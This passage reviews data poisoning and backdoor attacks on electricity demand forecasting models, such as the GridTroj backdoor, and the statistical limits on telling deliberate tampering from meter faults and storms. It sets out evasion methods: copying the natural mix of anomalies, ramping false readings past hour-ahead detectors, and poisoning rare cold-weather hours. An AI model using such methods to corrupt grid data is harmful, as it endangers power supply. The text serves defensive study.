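The main change is the spread of backdoor attacks from image recognition to forecasting. A backdoored model forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its live inputs, and then it produces a forecast the attacker chose in advance. The attacker has to tamper with the training data first and the live data later. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense, notes that backdoor attacks typically insert only a small number of poisoned samples. They therefore usually change far less data than an attack that alters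 half of all hours.

These papers also describe more plausible ways to poison the data. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the attacker poisons a dataset that other organizations later download or receive from a supplier, and doesn't need to know which model they will train on it. Forecasting power consumption is one of its examples. *BadTime* (2025) assumes that the victim sends its data to an outside training platform that the attacker controls. *TimeGuard* criticizes that attack for requiring control over all the input variables, which usually come from separate sources. *BadTime* describes a trigger in only a few variables once the model is running, but a hostile training platform is still a demanding assumption for a utility that trains its own models.

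*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents GridTroj, a backdoor for forecasts of small local resources such as solar panels and wind turbines. It searches past data for real stretches that would have led to costly decisions, then uses slightly modified copies of them as the false outcomes. GridTroj produced almost no impossible values, such as solar output at night, which earlier backdoors sometimes left.

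Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance against GridTroj. Chen and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned sample a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored 0.504 and 0.505 on GridTroj, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on an older attack that poisons half of the samples. They had also trained on data known to be clean, which a utility that suspects its historical data would not have.

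The poisoned model remained nearly as accurate as a clean one on ordinary inputs. When the trigger appeared in simulations of economic dispatch, which chooses the cheapest way to supply power, operating costs averaged 18.5% above the best achievable, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. In a more complex test that also scheduled electric vehicle charging, the false forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough and the network had to buy power at peak prices. All these results come from standard test networks, not a working grid.

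Some poisoning leaves no trace in the stored data. In federated learning, customers keep their own readings and send only model updates to a central server. Agah and colleagues describe an attack on load forecasting in which compromised participants send false updates. These updates can make the shared model wrong even when every stored reading is correct.

### Natural doubles

Many of these alterations have a natural double, a fault or event that leaves much the same shape in the record.

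| Simulated poisoning | Natural double | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| One meter scaled by a constant ratio | Wrong meter factor | It may not fail at all |
| Random multipliers on scattered hours | Sensor spikes | Far too many hours, on nearly every day |
| Demand lowered for weeks | Lockdown or factory closure | Related areas and customers show no matching fall |
| Ramp over several days | Heat wave or cold spell | Temperatures do not explain the rise |
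| Slow bias over months | Sensor drift | Many independent meters move together |
| Data swapped between zones | Mislabeled meter | Labels would have to switch back and forth |
| Altered peaks | Rare weather | Neighboring areas have ordinary demand |
| Small optimized changes | Ordinary noise | The errors favor one forecast direction |
| Backdoor with realistic outcomes | Real but unusual days | The same trigger precedes the same outcome too often |

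A wrong meter factor is the natural fault that most closely resembles poisoning. If a technician's mistake multiplies every reading by 1.2 from March 1, and an intruder does the same to a correct copy of the archive, the two series are identical in every hour. Multiplying readings by a constant is also one of the simplest attacks to carry out.

Swapping two zones' readings looks like either a load transfer or a labeling error. If one zone uses 100 MW and the other 30 MW, the swap lowers the first series by 70 MW and raises the second by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged, as if operators had moved 70 MW of customers from the first zone to the second. But a labeling error usually persists until somebody corrects it, so swaps on scattered days are hard to explain as an accident.

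A slow bias in one meter, such as readings that creep upward by 0.5% a month, probably means the meter needs calibration. The same drift in twenty meters of different ages and makes suggests a common cause, which could be poisoning or a faulty setting in software they share.

An intruder can alter demand peaks by changing very few hours of data. The coldest 100 hours make up about 0.6% of a two-year history, close to the 0.5% of hours that Ruggles and colleagues flagged as odd in the US data, so the amount of strange data would not raise suspicion. Real cold also increases demand in neighboring areas, so the intruder would have to alter several areas' records to make the changes look like the effect of weather.

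Some real changes in load resemble poisoning and last for months. *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification‐Based Load Forecasting Tool* (2025) warns that attacks may imitate the load patterns of a pandemic, when offices close and people stay at home. A forecaster would know about a lockdown, but a factory that cuts a shift without announcing it may cause a similar drop that the forecaster cannot explain.

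The large random attacks that made up the early benchmarks resemble natural trouble the least. If an attack selects each hour independently with 40% probability, the chance that a given day is untouched is $0.6^{24}$, or about one in 200,000, so almost no day in the history would be intact. Natural faults cluster, because a broken meter stays broken and a storm lasts for days, so even a bad record usually has long clean stretches.

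The share of bad hours alone is weaker evidence. In one of the 2022 tests by Luo and colleagues, the random factors varied so much that about 11% of hours would have had negative demand. SEC, one of the two authorities that Ruggles and colleagues left out of their dataset, had an even higher share of hours with negative or zero demand. A utility would reject both histories as unusable, whatever the cause.

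### The record of real incidents

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a grid model's training data. The incidents that researchers cite as motivation are other kinds of attack.

In December 2015, suspected Russian hackers used stolen login credentials to attack three distribution utilities in Ukraine and briefly cut power to about a quarter of a million people, according to E&E News. The attack was deliberate, but a drop in recorded demand would have accurately reflected the outage. The attack also showed that outsiders could get deep enough into a utility's systems to do physical harm.

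*A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* also mentions a 2018 attack on a major US load forecasting provider, without naming the company. This may be the attack of March 29, 2018 on Energy Services Group, a Massachusetts company that handles billing and scheduling for pipelines and utilities. E&E News' *Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat* reported that at least five major energy companies cut their digital connections to it. Utility Dive quoted a consultant who said customers had been unable to use its pricing platform for days. These accounts describe a loss of service, so the incident matters for poisoning mainly because an intruder at a shared supplier might reach many companies' data at once.

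On March 5, 2019, attackers flooded the firewalls of the renewable energy company sPower with traffic, and operators lost contact with about a dozen generation sites for five minutes each, as Security Affairs reported. Power generation continued. In a data history, the attack would appear as a few short gaps, which look like ordinary communication failures and would do little to mislead a model trained on the data.

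Tampering with a meter to lower a bill is electricity theft rather than deliberate poisoning. It can mislead a model trained on household readings, but only as a side effect, and it does not change a balancing authority's total, which doesn't depend on customers' meters.

The lack of confirmed poisoning is weak evidence that it has never happened. Utilities often replace odd values automatically without investigating the cause, and a poor forecast has many innocent explanations. Companies also have little reason to publicize a corrupted archive. The sPower attack came to light through an emergency report to the US Department of Energy, on a form that E&E News describes as reserved for major interruptions such as storms and fuel shortages. Altering a few archived values would not cause an interruption, so it would be unlikely to prompt such a report.

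Nobody knows how likely a successful poisoning is to become public, but suppose the chance were 5%. Even after ten such attacks, there would be about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) that none had become public. The lack of public reports isn't evidence that attacks are taking place, either, and an intruder with access to a utility's systems may prefer a faster way to cause harm, as the attackers in Ukraine did.

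## Can the data alone reveal whether an anomaly was deliberate?

A utility that finds an anomaly in its historical data can measure how long the anomaly lasted, compare it with the weather or run it through a classifier. The accuracy of all such tests has the same mathematical limit, which depends on how much natural and poisoned anomalies differ in the data. An attacker who imitates natural anomalies can reduce that difference, in principle to zero.

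### The limit on any test

Let $N$ be the probability distribution of natural anomalies and $Q$ the distribution of poisoned ones. A test picks out some set $A$ of anomalies and labels them as poisoning. Its detection rate is $Q(A)$, the share of poisoned anomalies that fall in the set, and its false alarm rate is $N(A)$, the share of natural anomalies that do. The total variation distance between $N$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set:

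$$TV(N,Q) = \max_A |Q(A)-N(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |q(x)-n(x)|$$

Here $n(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of one particular anomaly $x$. The gap for any one test cannot be larger than the largest gap, so every test obeys

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false alarm rate} + TV(N,Q)$$

Suppose a test can see only the shape of an anomaly, and the shapes occur in these made-up proportions:

| Shape | Natural | Poisoned | Difference |
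|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spike | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Step to a new level | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The differences add up to 0.8, and half of that gives a distance of 0.4. A utility that treats every step as poisoning catches 50% of the poisoned anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of the natural ones. If it also treats every spike as poisoning, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 40%. The gap between the two rates is 40 percentage points under both rules, and no other rule based on the shapes can widen it.

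Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive the same bound for telling machine-written text from human writing and show that the best test reaches it. That test computes how much likelier each case is under one distribution than under the other, and flags the case when the ratio is high enough. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) states the result in terms of errors, showing that unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap, every test will sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a real case. In the example, the two error rates add up to at least 60% for any test.

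The total variation distance (TV) also limits a detector's AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, no detector's AUC can exceed $\frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{1}{2}TV^2$, which is 0.82 for a distance of 0.4. But a low AUC does not prove that the distance is small. Two detectors scored about 0.5 against the GridTroj backdoor, and a better test of the same data may exist.

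An attacker can choose $Q$, and planting flat lines, spikes and steps in the natural proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 brings the distance to zero. The detection rate then equals the false alarm rate, so the utility would do just as well by picking at random which anomalies to call deliberate. The attacker needs to know the natural mix, but the counts that Ruggles and colleagues published are a reasonable start.

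Copying the shapes of natural anomalies is enough to hide an attack only if the test uses no other data. Adding temperature, the time of day or the demand of neighboring areas can increase the statistical distance between deliberate and natural anomalies and never reduces it. The attacker then has to imitate more, and imitating every column of a large archive perfectly would be hard. The limit on detection does not apply to independent records that the attacker cannot reach, such as a technician's repair log.

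The utility does not know $N$ exactly, and $N$ varies from place to place. Suppose a second utility has many meters with wrong meter factors, so steps make up half of its natural anomalies. The rule that flags every step as deliberate has a false alarm rate of 10% at the first utility and 50% at the second. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) raises this problem for essays, where the innocent cases come from many kinds of writers, and notes that earlier work on the limit assumed both distributions were known.

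### Planted patterns and natural ones

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a planted pattern from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. As evidence, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, without changing the labels. An image classifier trained on the altered collection was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when a hat was added to it. Hats also occur in ordinary photographs, so a detector would need some reason to flag the pasted hats and not the others.

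Another demonstration used unaltered training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary classifier label the picture "tennis ball." The classifier already had a weakness that an attacker could use, and no search for tampering would have found it.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense relies on some assumption, stated or not, and they sort existing defenses by those assumptions. The last column of the table below adds a rough equivalent for demand data.

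| Assumption | How it can fail | Equivalent for demand data |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model | An attacker who knows the defense avoids forming one | Poisoned hours have unusual residuals |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | The attacker uses something larger but natural, like a hat | False values are spikes or steps |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | The attacker leaves the labels correct | False hours make forecasts of other hours worse |
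| Every important natural feature appears in more examples than the attacker can alter | Some important features are rare | Every kind of weather fills many hours of the history |

Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small images. In one experiment, a poisoned model classified only 20% of images with the trigger correctly. After they removed the 10% of training examples that the detector scored highest and retrained the model, it classified 85% correctly, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. In one of the eight experiments, the assumption failed until they used smaller subsets. It could fail more seriously in a record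 of electricity demand, where the strongest rare feature might be extreme cold.

The argument applies only partly to demand records. Khaddaj and colleagues stress that almost nobody can formally describe the distribution of natural images. Much more is known about demand, which equals generation minus interchange, varies with the time of day and the temperature, and usually rises and falls with demand in neighboring areas. These facts supply the kind of assumptions that image researchers lack, and they can expose many false values.

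The known structure of demand data is much less useful for establishing intent than for finding errors. An interchange feed that fails and one that is deliberately blocked break the same accounting rule, and a wrong meter factor looks the same whoever entered it. Knowing this structure therefore weakens the argument against relying on the data alone to find errors, but hardly weakens it for attribution.

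### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to prove the opposite in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They prove that if a backdoor attack on labeled data works, a statistical test can detect it, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

The test scores how badly an example fits a dataset. It uses these scores to build a set of well-fitting examples, large enough that a new example from the same source falls inside at least, say, 90% of the time. It does the same for a second dataset. If the two datasets are independent and neither depends on the order of its examples, a new example should fall inside both sets at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time. A lower figure means one of these conditions has failed, and the proof connects successful poisoning to such a failure.

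The result requires a data source that was clean at some point, and Khaddaj and colleagues say every defense needs an assumption of this kind. The test is also guaranteed only to do better than guessing. Esfandiari and colleagues restrict the result to classification, leaving out regression and time series, so it does not cover load forecasting. Order matters a great deal in hourly demand, because demand at 6 p.m. is much closer to demand at 5 p.m. than to demand at 3 a.m.

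Even a version for time series would probably have trouble telling whether a change was deliberate. Image datasets don't normally change by themselves, so a departure from the clean version is suspicious, but a grid's data changes whenever a factory closes or a data center opens. A test that compared this year's record with a trusted one from five years ago would detect those changes too.

Newer defenses also start with trusted information. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, relies on a small set of examples independently verified as clean or poisoned. A utility could build such a set only by finding out what caused some of its past anomalies, which would require evidence other than the values themselves.

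### Why most accusations would be wrong

A test can be quite accurate and still be wrong most of the times it accuses someone. Take the 9,016 hours that Ruggles and colleagues flagged in US demand data, and assume for the sake of the calculation that all of them were natural. Now add 90 poisoned hours, and apply a test that detects 90% of poisoned hours and has a false alarm rate of 5%. By the limit above, such a test can exist only if the total variation distance is at least 0.85, so this is a generous assumption. The share of accusations that are correct is

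$$\frac{0.90 \times 90}{0.90 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 9{,}016} = \frac{81}{81 + 451} \approx 15\%$$

The test flags 532 hours as deliberate poisoning, but 451 of them are false alarms. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only to about 17%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same point about software that watches computer networks for intruders. When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits the system's performance.

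The figure of 90 poisoned hours is invented, and the true number may well be zero, since there is no publicly confirmed case. If it were nine, fewer than 2% of accusations would be correct. Flags with natural causes remain common. *Estimated hourly electricity demand profiles for each county*, a recent dataset that uses the Ruggles method, adjusted 1.5% of the raw values, counting both missing and anomalous ones.

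False alarms are more manageable for a single utility. An average balancing authority in the Ruggles data had about 42 flagged hours a year, so a 5% false alarm rate would produce about two false accusations a year. A utility could investigate those two hours, but it could not reasonably call the police or discard its archive each time. An alarm with this error rate therefore justifies little more than checking other records.

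### Many altered hours are easier to detect than one

The limit looks less severe when a utility can judge many anomalies together. In the three-shape example, suppose ten independent anomalies all have the same kind of origin, either natural or poisoned. If the utility calls the whole group poisoned whenever at least three of the ten are steps, it will correctly flag about 95% of poisoned groups and wrongly flag about 7% of natural ones, a gap of 88 points compared with 40 for a single anomaly.

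Chakraborty and colleagues' main reply to pessimism about detecting machine-written text is that enough independent samples make reliable detection possible for any nonzero distance $\delta$ between the distributions. The number needed grows roughly as $1/\delta^2$, so halving the distance requires about four times as many samples. If the distance is zero, more samples do not help. In one of their experiments, judging two passages from the same source instead of one raised a detector's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

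Their typical case is a social media account whose posts all come from either a person or a machine. A demand history is harder because a few poisoned hours may sit among thousands of natural anomalies. The utility can still check whether there are too many suspicious hours overall. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces this idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5.

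Tukey turned the comparison into a score:

$$HC = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\text{share of tests that are significant} - 0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}$$

A score of 2 or more suggests that at least one of the $n$ tests reflects a real effect. The psychologist's score is −0.43. In the example with 90 poisoned hours, the test classifies 532 of the 9,106 flagged hours as poisoned, compared with about 455 expected from a 5% false alarm rate alone, which gives a score of 3.7. The utility would have good evidence that its history contained something unusual, even though each hour classified as poisoned had only a 15% chance of being so.

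Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, describe evidence that is "cumulatively substantial" but "individually very weak." They simulated a million measurements of pure noise, then shifted 1,000 of them upward by two standard deviations. An improved version of Tukey's score, which tries many significance levels instead of only 5%, clearly separated sets containing shifted measurements from sets of pure noise. But about 23,000 of the unshifted measurements would lie above two standard deviations by chance, along with about 500 of the shifted ones, so a measurement picked at random from that group would have only about a 2% chance of having been shifted.

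Donoho and Jin's 2004 theory covers the case where a fraction $n^{-\beta}$ of $n$ measurements is shifted by $\sqrt{2r\log n}$ standard deviations. In very large samples, an overall excess becomes detectable once $r$ exceeds $\beta - 0.5$ for $\beta$ between 0.5 and 0.75, or $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ for rarer changes, with $\beta$ between 0.75 and 1. The individual altered measurements can be identified only when $r$ exceeds $\beta$. For a four-year hourly history in which 14 hours have been raised, these two boundaries are about 2.3 and 4 standard deviations. With a forecasting model whose typical errors are 3.5%, they correspond to increases of roughly 10% and 18%. Increases below 10% would be undetectable, and those between 10% and 18% would be detectable only as an overall excess, without showing which hours were altered. These figures are rough because the theory assumes independent, normally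 distributed noise, and Donoho and Jin warn that very large samples may be needed near the boundary.

The assumption of independence is weak for grid data because natural faults come in runs. A stuck meter can produce dozens of flagged hours, and a test that classifies one of them as deliberate is likely to classify them all that way. If the flagged hours came in runs of four that always got the same classification, the random variation in the count would double and the score of 3.7 would fall to about 1.8. With runs of ten, it would fall to 1.2, which would be unremarkable.

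In a mathematical study of the improved score, *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008), Hall and Jin found that dependence between near neighbors makes little difference in very large samples. It can still matter at the sample sizes in this example. Under strong, long-range dependence, the score behaves as if only one value had been kept from each large block of data. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) left open how to adapt the method to such data. A utility could count each run as a single event, but it would then have far fewer events in which to detect an excess.

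Calculating the excess also requires knowing how often the test flags natural trouble. If the true false alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, natural trouble alone would lead to about 546 accusations, more than the 532 in the example. One bad storm season or a faulty software update could easily cause that difference. So an excess is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that anyone tampered with the data.

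### How hiding limits the damage

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to limit the damage. Suppose the historical data contain 1,000 hours with similar weather at a similar time of day, and an attacker raises demand in 10 of them by 20%. The average across all 1,000 hours rises by $10 \times 20\% / 1{,}000 = 0.2\%$. On a demand of 10,000 MW that is 20 MW, far less than the ordinary forecast error. To raise the average by 5%, the attacker would have to raise 250 of the hours by 20%, and a quarter of these hours would then look wrong.

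The total variation bound makes the trade more general. Let $N$ and $Q$ now describe whole histories, with all their natural faults included, and let $B$ be the set of histories from which training produces a badly wrong model. The same inequality gives

$$Q(B) \le N(B) + TV(N,Q)$$

If natural trouble ruins 2% of models and the distance between natural and poisoned histories is 0.1, the attacker can ruin at most 12%. If the attacker imitated natural histories perfectly, poisoned histories would be no more harmful than ordinary ones. An attacker can ruin many more models by always imitating the 2% of natural histories that do the most damage. The distance is then large, and a test could flag exactly those histories, but if attacks are rare, most flagged histories would be natural.

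*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports a similar trade-off in experiments on backdoored image classifiers. Poisoning many samples made a backdoor hard to remove but easier to detect than poisoning few. When few samples were poisoned, the defender could repair the model without knowing whether anyone had attacked it. The paper's defenses stopped every attack tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. These defenses needed trusted data equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet.

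This is encouraging for a utility that can verify a small part of its archive, but the utility shouldn't rely on it too heavily. GridTroj evaded two detectors and still made simulated grid operation much more expensive. The inequality does not rule that out, because evading two detectors does not make the total variation distance zero. The inequality also covers only harm that comes from the training data, and someone who uses a backdoor tampers with the live inputs too. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball example shows that a well-chosen live input can do damage even when the training data is untouched.

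### Why rare conditions are the exception

A model is harder to poison when it averages over many hours, but extreme weather provides few. Suppose the history contains only 30 hours of extreme cold and an attacker raises the readings for 10 of them by 10%. The average over all 30 hours rises by $10 \times 10\% / 30 = 3.3\%$. This attack alters the same number of hours as the earlier attack on ordinary hours and changes each by half as much, but its effect is about 17 times as great.

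If demand in such weather is normally 13,000 MW, a forecast based on that average would be about 430 MW too high. An attacker who lowered the ten hours instead would make the forecast too low by the same amount, when a shortage is most dangerous. A regression with a smooth temperature curve is also fitted to milder hours, so its forecast might move less than the simple average.

Khaddaj and colleagues describe the same weakness in defenses that assume every important feature appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. These defenses can guarantee that a small attack will fail, but only if the model does not rely on rare features, and many features that matter for accuracy are rare. A forecasting model that did not rely on its 30 coldest hours would be safe from this attack, but it would have learned nothing from the coldest weather on record.

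Rare hours also have few others to compare them with, and because extreme cold comes in spells, those few may not be independent. If the typical random error of a single hour is about 4.4% and the 30 hours were independent, their average would be uncertain by about 0.8%, and a shift of 3.3% would be easy to detect. If the 30 hours came from three cold nights, and the errors within each night tended to go the same way, they would amount to only about three independent observations. The uncertainty would then be about 2.5%, and a shift of 3.3% could easily be chance.

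The usual checks are also weakest here. According to Ruggles and colleagues, EIA is cautious about calling high values errors because rare peaks matter so much in planning, and its rule would not flag a 10% increase. Physics can't settle whether a high reading is false, because real demand can also climb unusually fast in extreme cold. Low readings are no easier to judge, since load shedding like that in Texas in 2021 also produces them in accurate records.

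## How well do detectors separate attacks from faults and unusual days in experiments?

Some experiments with grid data test how well detectors flag anomalies, and others test how well they identify the cause. Detectors flag large errors in hourly data very reliably. The overlap between natural and poisoned data limits every detector's ability to identify the cause. Most of the high scores on that task come from simulated networks, where the researchers know the cause of each disturbance because they created it.

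### Flagging readings that do not fit a forecast

Luo's group, which ran the 2018 benchmark of attacks on load forecasting, also designed a detector for utilities that forecast demand one hour ahead. These forecasts depend heavily on the latest reading, which may arrive late or be wrong. The detector checks each new reading in four steps:

1. It fits the vanilla model, with the previous hour's demand as an extra variable, to the last two years of hourly data.
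2. It calculates the fitted model's percentage error in each of those 17,520 hours, then the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the errors.
3. It forecasts the newest hour and flags the reading if its percentage error lies outside the range from $\mu - h\sigma$ to $\mu + h\sigma$, where $h$ is a number the user chooses.
4. It replaces a flagged reading with the forecast, moves the two-year window forward by an hour and starts again.

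The threshold is adaptive because $\sigma$ changes as the window moves. If the model has recently been less accurate, the detector tolerates larger errors.

The extra variable makes the model accurate enough to detect fairly small changes. On New England data for 2015, its MAPE was 0.84% when the previous hour's reading was correct and 1.46% when a forecast replaced that reading. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a MAPE of 0.84% means a standard deviation of about 1.05%. With $h=4$, the detector would then flag readings more than about 4.2% away from the forecast.

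To test the detector, the group raised randomly chosen readings in the 2015 data. When it raised half of the readings by 10% and set $h$ to 4 or 5, the detector missed fewer than 0.8% of the altered hours and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.8% of the normal ones. The forecasts had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.17%. With a smaller $h$, the detector rejected too many good readings, and with a larger one it accepted too many false readings.

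The group also compared the adaptive detector with three simpler methods, using false increases from 1.25% to 40%. Two of these, both common in the industry, flag readings more than two standard deviations from average demand. One uses the average for the whole year, and the other uses the average for that hour of the day. Neither accounts for the weather, so a false increase on a mild day can easily stay within the normal range. The third uses the vanilla model with a fixed threshold of 20%. The adaptive detector did best overall, followed by the fixed threshold.

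When readings were falsely raised by the smallest amounts, detecting more of them did not always improve the forecasts. Demand had grown between 2013 and 2015, so the model tended to forecast too little demand, and undetected false increases partly offset this error. Better forecasts therefore do not prove better detection.

A false alarm rate of 0.8% could also include many false alarms on unusual days. A detector whose only false alarms covered every hour of the three coldest days of the year, 72 hours in all, would have a rate of about 0.8% for the year. The test did not score such days separately. Holidays are another likely weak point, because the vanilla model has no holiday variable and treats Thanksgiving like any other Thursday in November. Adding the previous hour's demand helps later in the day, but probably not when demand fails to rise as usual in the morning.

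### Attacks that last for many hours

Relying on the previous reading creates a weakness, because once the detector accepts a slightly false value, it bases the next forecast on that value. Suppose that each 1% error in one reading shifts the next forecast by 0.9%, and that an intruder adds two more percentage points to the readings every hour. After ten hours, the readings are 20% too high. The previous hour's reading was 18% too high, which raised the forecast by 16.2%, so the gap between reading and forecast is only 3.8% and the detector accepts the reading. If the intruder then holds the increase at 20%, the gap shrinks to 2%.

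Yue and colleagues designed their 2019 method for attacks like this, in which a skilled adversary coordinates changes over a long run of readings. They expected such attacks to defeat existing bad-data checks. Their method uses descriptive analytics, which generally means summarizing how data normally behave, such as the usual demand at a given hour and season. Unlike an hour-ahead forecast, a summary based on older data does not rise with the false readings.

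One detector has two versions, called an integrated solution and a hybrid implementation. The hybrid caught more of the false values with significantly fewer false alarms, and a utility can run it during forecasting. Both versions repair the data without identifying who or what changed it. A long departure from normal can also be real, as when a factory closes. If a utility replaced those readings, it would keep forecasting demand that no longer existed.

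### What a strict detector found in a real history

Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack applied a detector to whole archives of daily consumption. It fits a regression on temperature, wind and the previous day's consumption, then looks only at the largest residual. Let $p$ be the probability of a residual that extreme, judging by the spread of all the others. In a history of $n$ days, the probability that at least one ordinary day would produce such a residual is

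$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If this probability is below 1%, the procedure replaces the value, refits the regression and looks for the next anomaly. Handling anomalies one at a time matters because a very large error can widen the spread enough to hide smaller ones. The standard is strict, since with about nine and a half years of daily data, a residual has to be roughly 4.5 standard deviations from the mean to count as an anomaly.

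Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack inserted 22 false values into a natural gas series of 4,667 days, including spikes, negative readings and a stuck meter. The procedure found 21. It missed one day of the stuck meter, when the repeated value was within 6% of the true one.

The procedure also flagged nine days in real electricity consumption data from February 2004 to July 2013. The dissertation gives the readings without units. The last column below adds major storms that hit the northeastern United States on those dates.

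| Date | Day | Reading | Replacement | Shortfall | Storm in the Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 15, 2007 | Tuesday | 511 | 668 | 23% | |
| September 5, 2008 | Friday | 599 | 666 | 10% | |
| April 25, 2009 | Saturday | 384 | 520 | 26% | |
| February 26, 2010 | Friday | 284 | 476 | 40% | Snow and high winds |
| February 27, 2010 | Saturday | 348 | 445 | 22% | Snow and high winds |
| August 28, 2011 | Sunday | 279 | 416 | 33% | Hurricane Irene |
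| October 29, 2011 | Saturday | 285 | 396 | 28% | Early snowstorm |
| October 30, 2011 | Sunday | 280 | 419 | 33% | Early snowstorm |
| August 25, 2012 | Saturday | 497 | 682 | 27% | |

The utility is anonymous, so the matching dates do not prove that the storms caused the flagged readings. But all three storms caused widespread outages, every flagged reading was too low, and five of the nine flagged dates are very unlikely to match the storms by chance. The procedure probably found real drops in demand caused by outages, and a forecaster may well want to replace those readings. An investigator who treated the same flags as signs of tampering would probably have been wrong at least five times.

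Six of the nine days fell on a weekend, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The regression has no variable for the day of the week, so the usual weekend drop in demand adds to any other shortfall. None of the nine was a US public holiday, which suggests that ordinary holiday drops, at least, stayed within the strict standard.

The dissertation is one of the few studies to report forecast errors separately for days with unusual weather, such as the coldest days and days much warmer than the day before. For the electricity series, cleaning reduced the error on these days by about 7% on average. Cleaning made no difference on humid days in the heating season or on days warmer than normal.

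The reason for that improvement is uncertain. For one gas utility, the forecasts improved greatly only in April and June 2012, the two months of the test year in which the procedure had replaced values. For a second gas utility, the improvement also came in the months with replaced values. This suggests that the test compared forecasts with cleaned data, so an improvement could come from removing a difficult day from the test instead of forecasting it better.

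### Nine algorithms on three national grids

Newer detectors can check one power plant's reported output against the output of all the others. *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues, 2026) compares nine algorithms on 20 years of hourly synthetic data for Switzerland, Spain and Germany. The team trained each algorithm separately for each of 33 plants. Most were hydroelectric plants, whose output can change quickly and is hard to predict.

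The researchers replaced a hydroelectric plant's output with an extreme value in 10% of the hours. The false reading showed full output if the plant was running at less than half its capacity, and zero if it was running at more than half. Both values are normal for a hydroelectric plant, so a check for impossible values would miss them. They are suspicious only when compared with the plant's recent output and with what the rest of the grid was doing.

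The best algorithms were neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, missed fewer than 5% of the false readings, but up to 12% of its alarms were false. The boosted trees and a simpler neural network usually kept false alarms below 5% of all alarms but missed more attacks. A method that compares each hour with the most similar hours in the training data did worse than the simple baseline.

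Those alarm figures depend on how common the anomalies are. The test data for each plant contained 34,944 hours, about 3,500 of them altered. If an algorithm catches 95% of the altered hours and 12% of its alarms are false, it wrongly flags about 450 normal hours, or 1.4% of them. If only 35 hours had been altered, an algorithm that still caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal hours would produce 33 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

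Two of the nine algorithms were trained only to predict a plant's output, with no examples of attacks, and they did nearly as well as the best of the others. That is useful because a utility rarely has confirmed attacks to learn from. Their typical error was 6–7% of the plant's capacity, and the team tuned them to detect false changes of at least 50 MW. Including the plant's output in the previous hour cut the error on the Swiss grid from about 20% to less than 10%. Adding the demand at every point on the network did not help.

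Altering the readings of up to three other Swiss plants at the same time hardly affected average detection performance, but an attacker who chose the right plants could hide a false reading much better. Gillioz and colleagues note that choosing them would require detailed knowledge of the grid.

None of this tests whether the algorithms can identify the cause of an anomaly. Gillioz and colleagues point out that the same on-off anomaly could be a malfunction or an attack, and their algorithms give both the same label. The data also contain no storms, holidays with faulty readings or broken meters that the algorithms might mistake for attacks.

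### Naming the cause of a gas anomaly

Akouemo and Povinelli (2016), in *Probabilistic anomaly detection in natural gas time series data*, added a second stage that tries to name the cause. A regression with weather inputs first finds the anomalies. A Bayesian maximum likelihood classifier, which has learned how known types of anomaly develop over time, then compares each new case with those types. In general, such a classifier picks the cause under which the observed data would be most probable:

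$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c P(x \mid c)$$

Here $x$ is the anomaly and $c$ is a possible cause. If a stuck meter produces a certain flat run with probability 0.2 and a broken gas main produces it with probability 0.001, the classifier attributes the run to a stuck meter. It can also label the cause of an anomaly as unknown.

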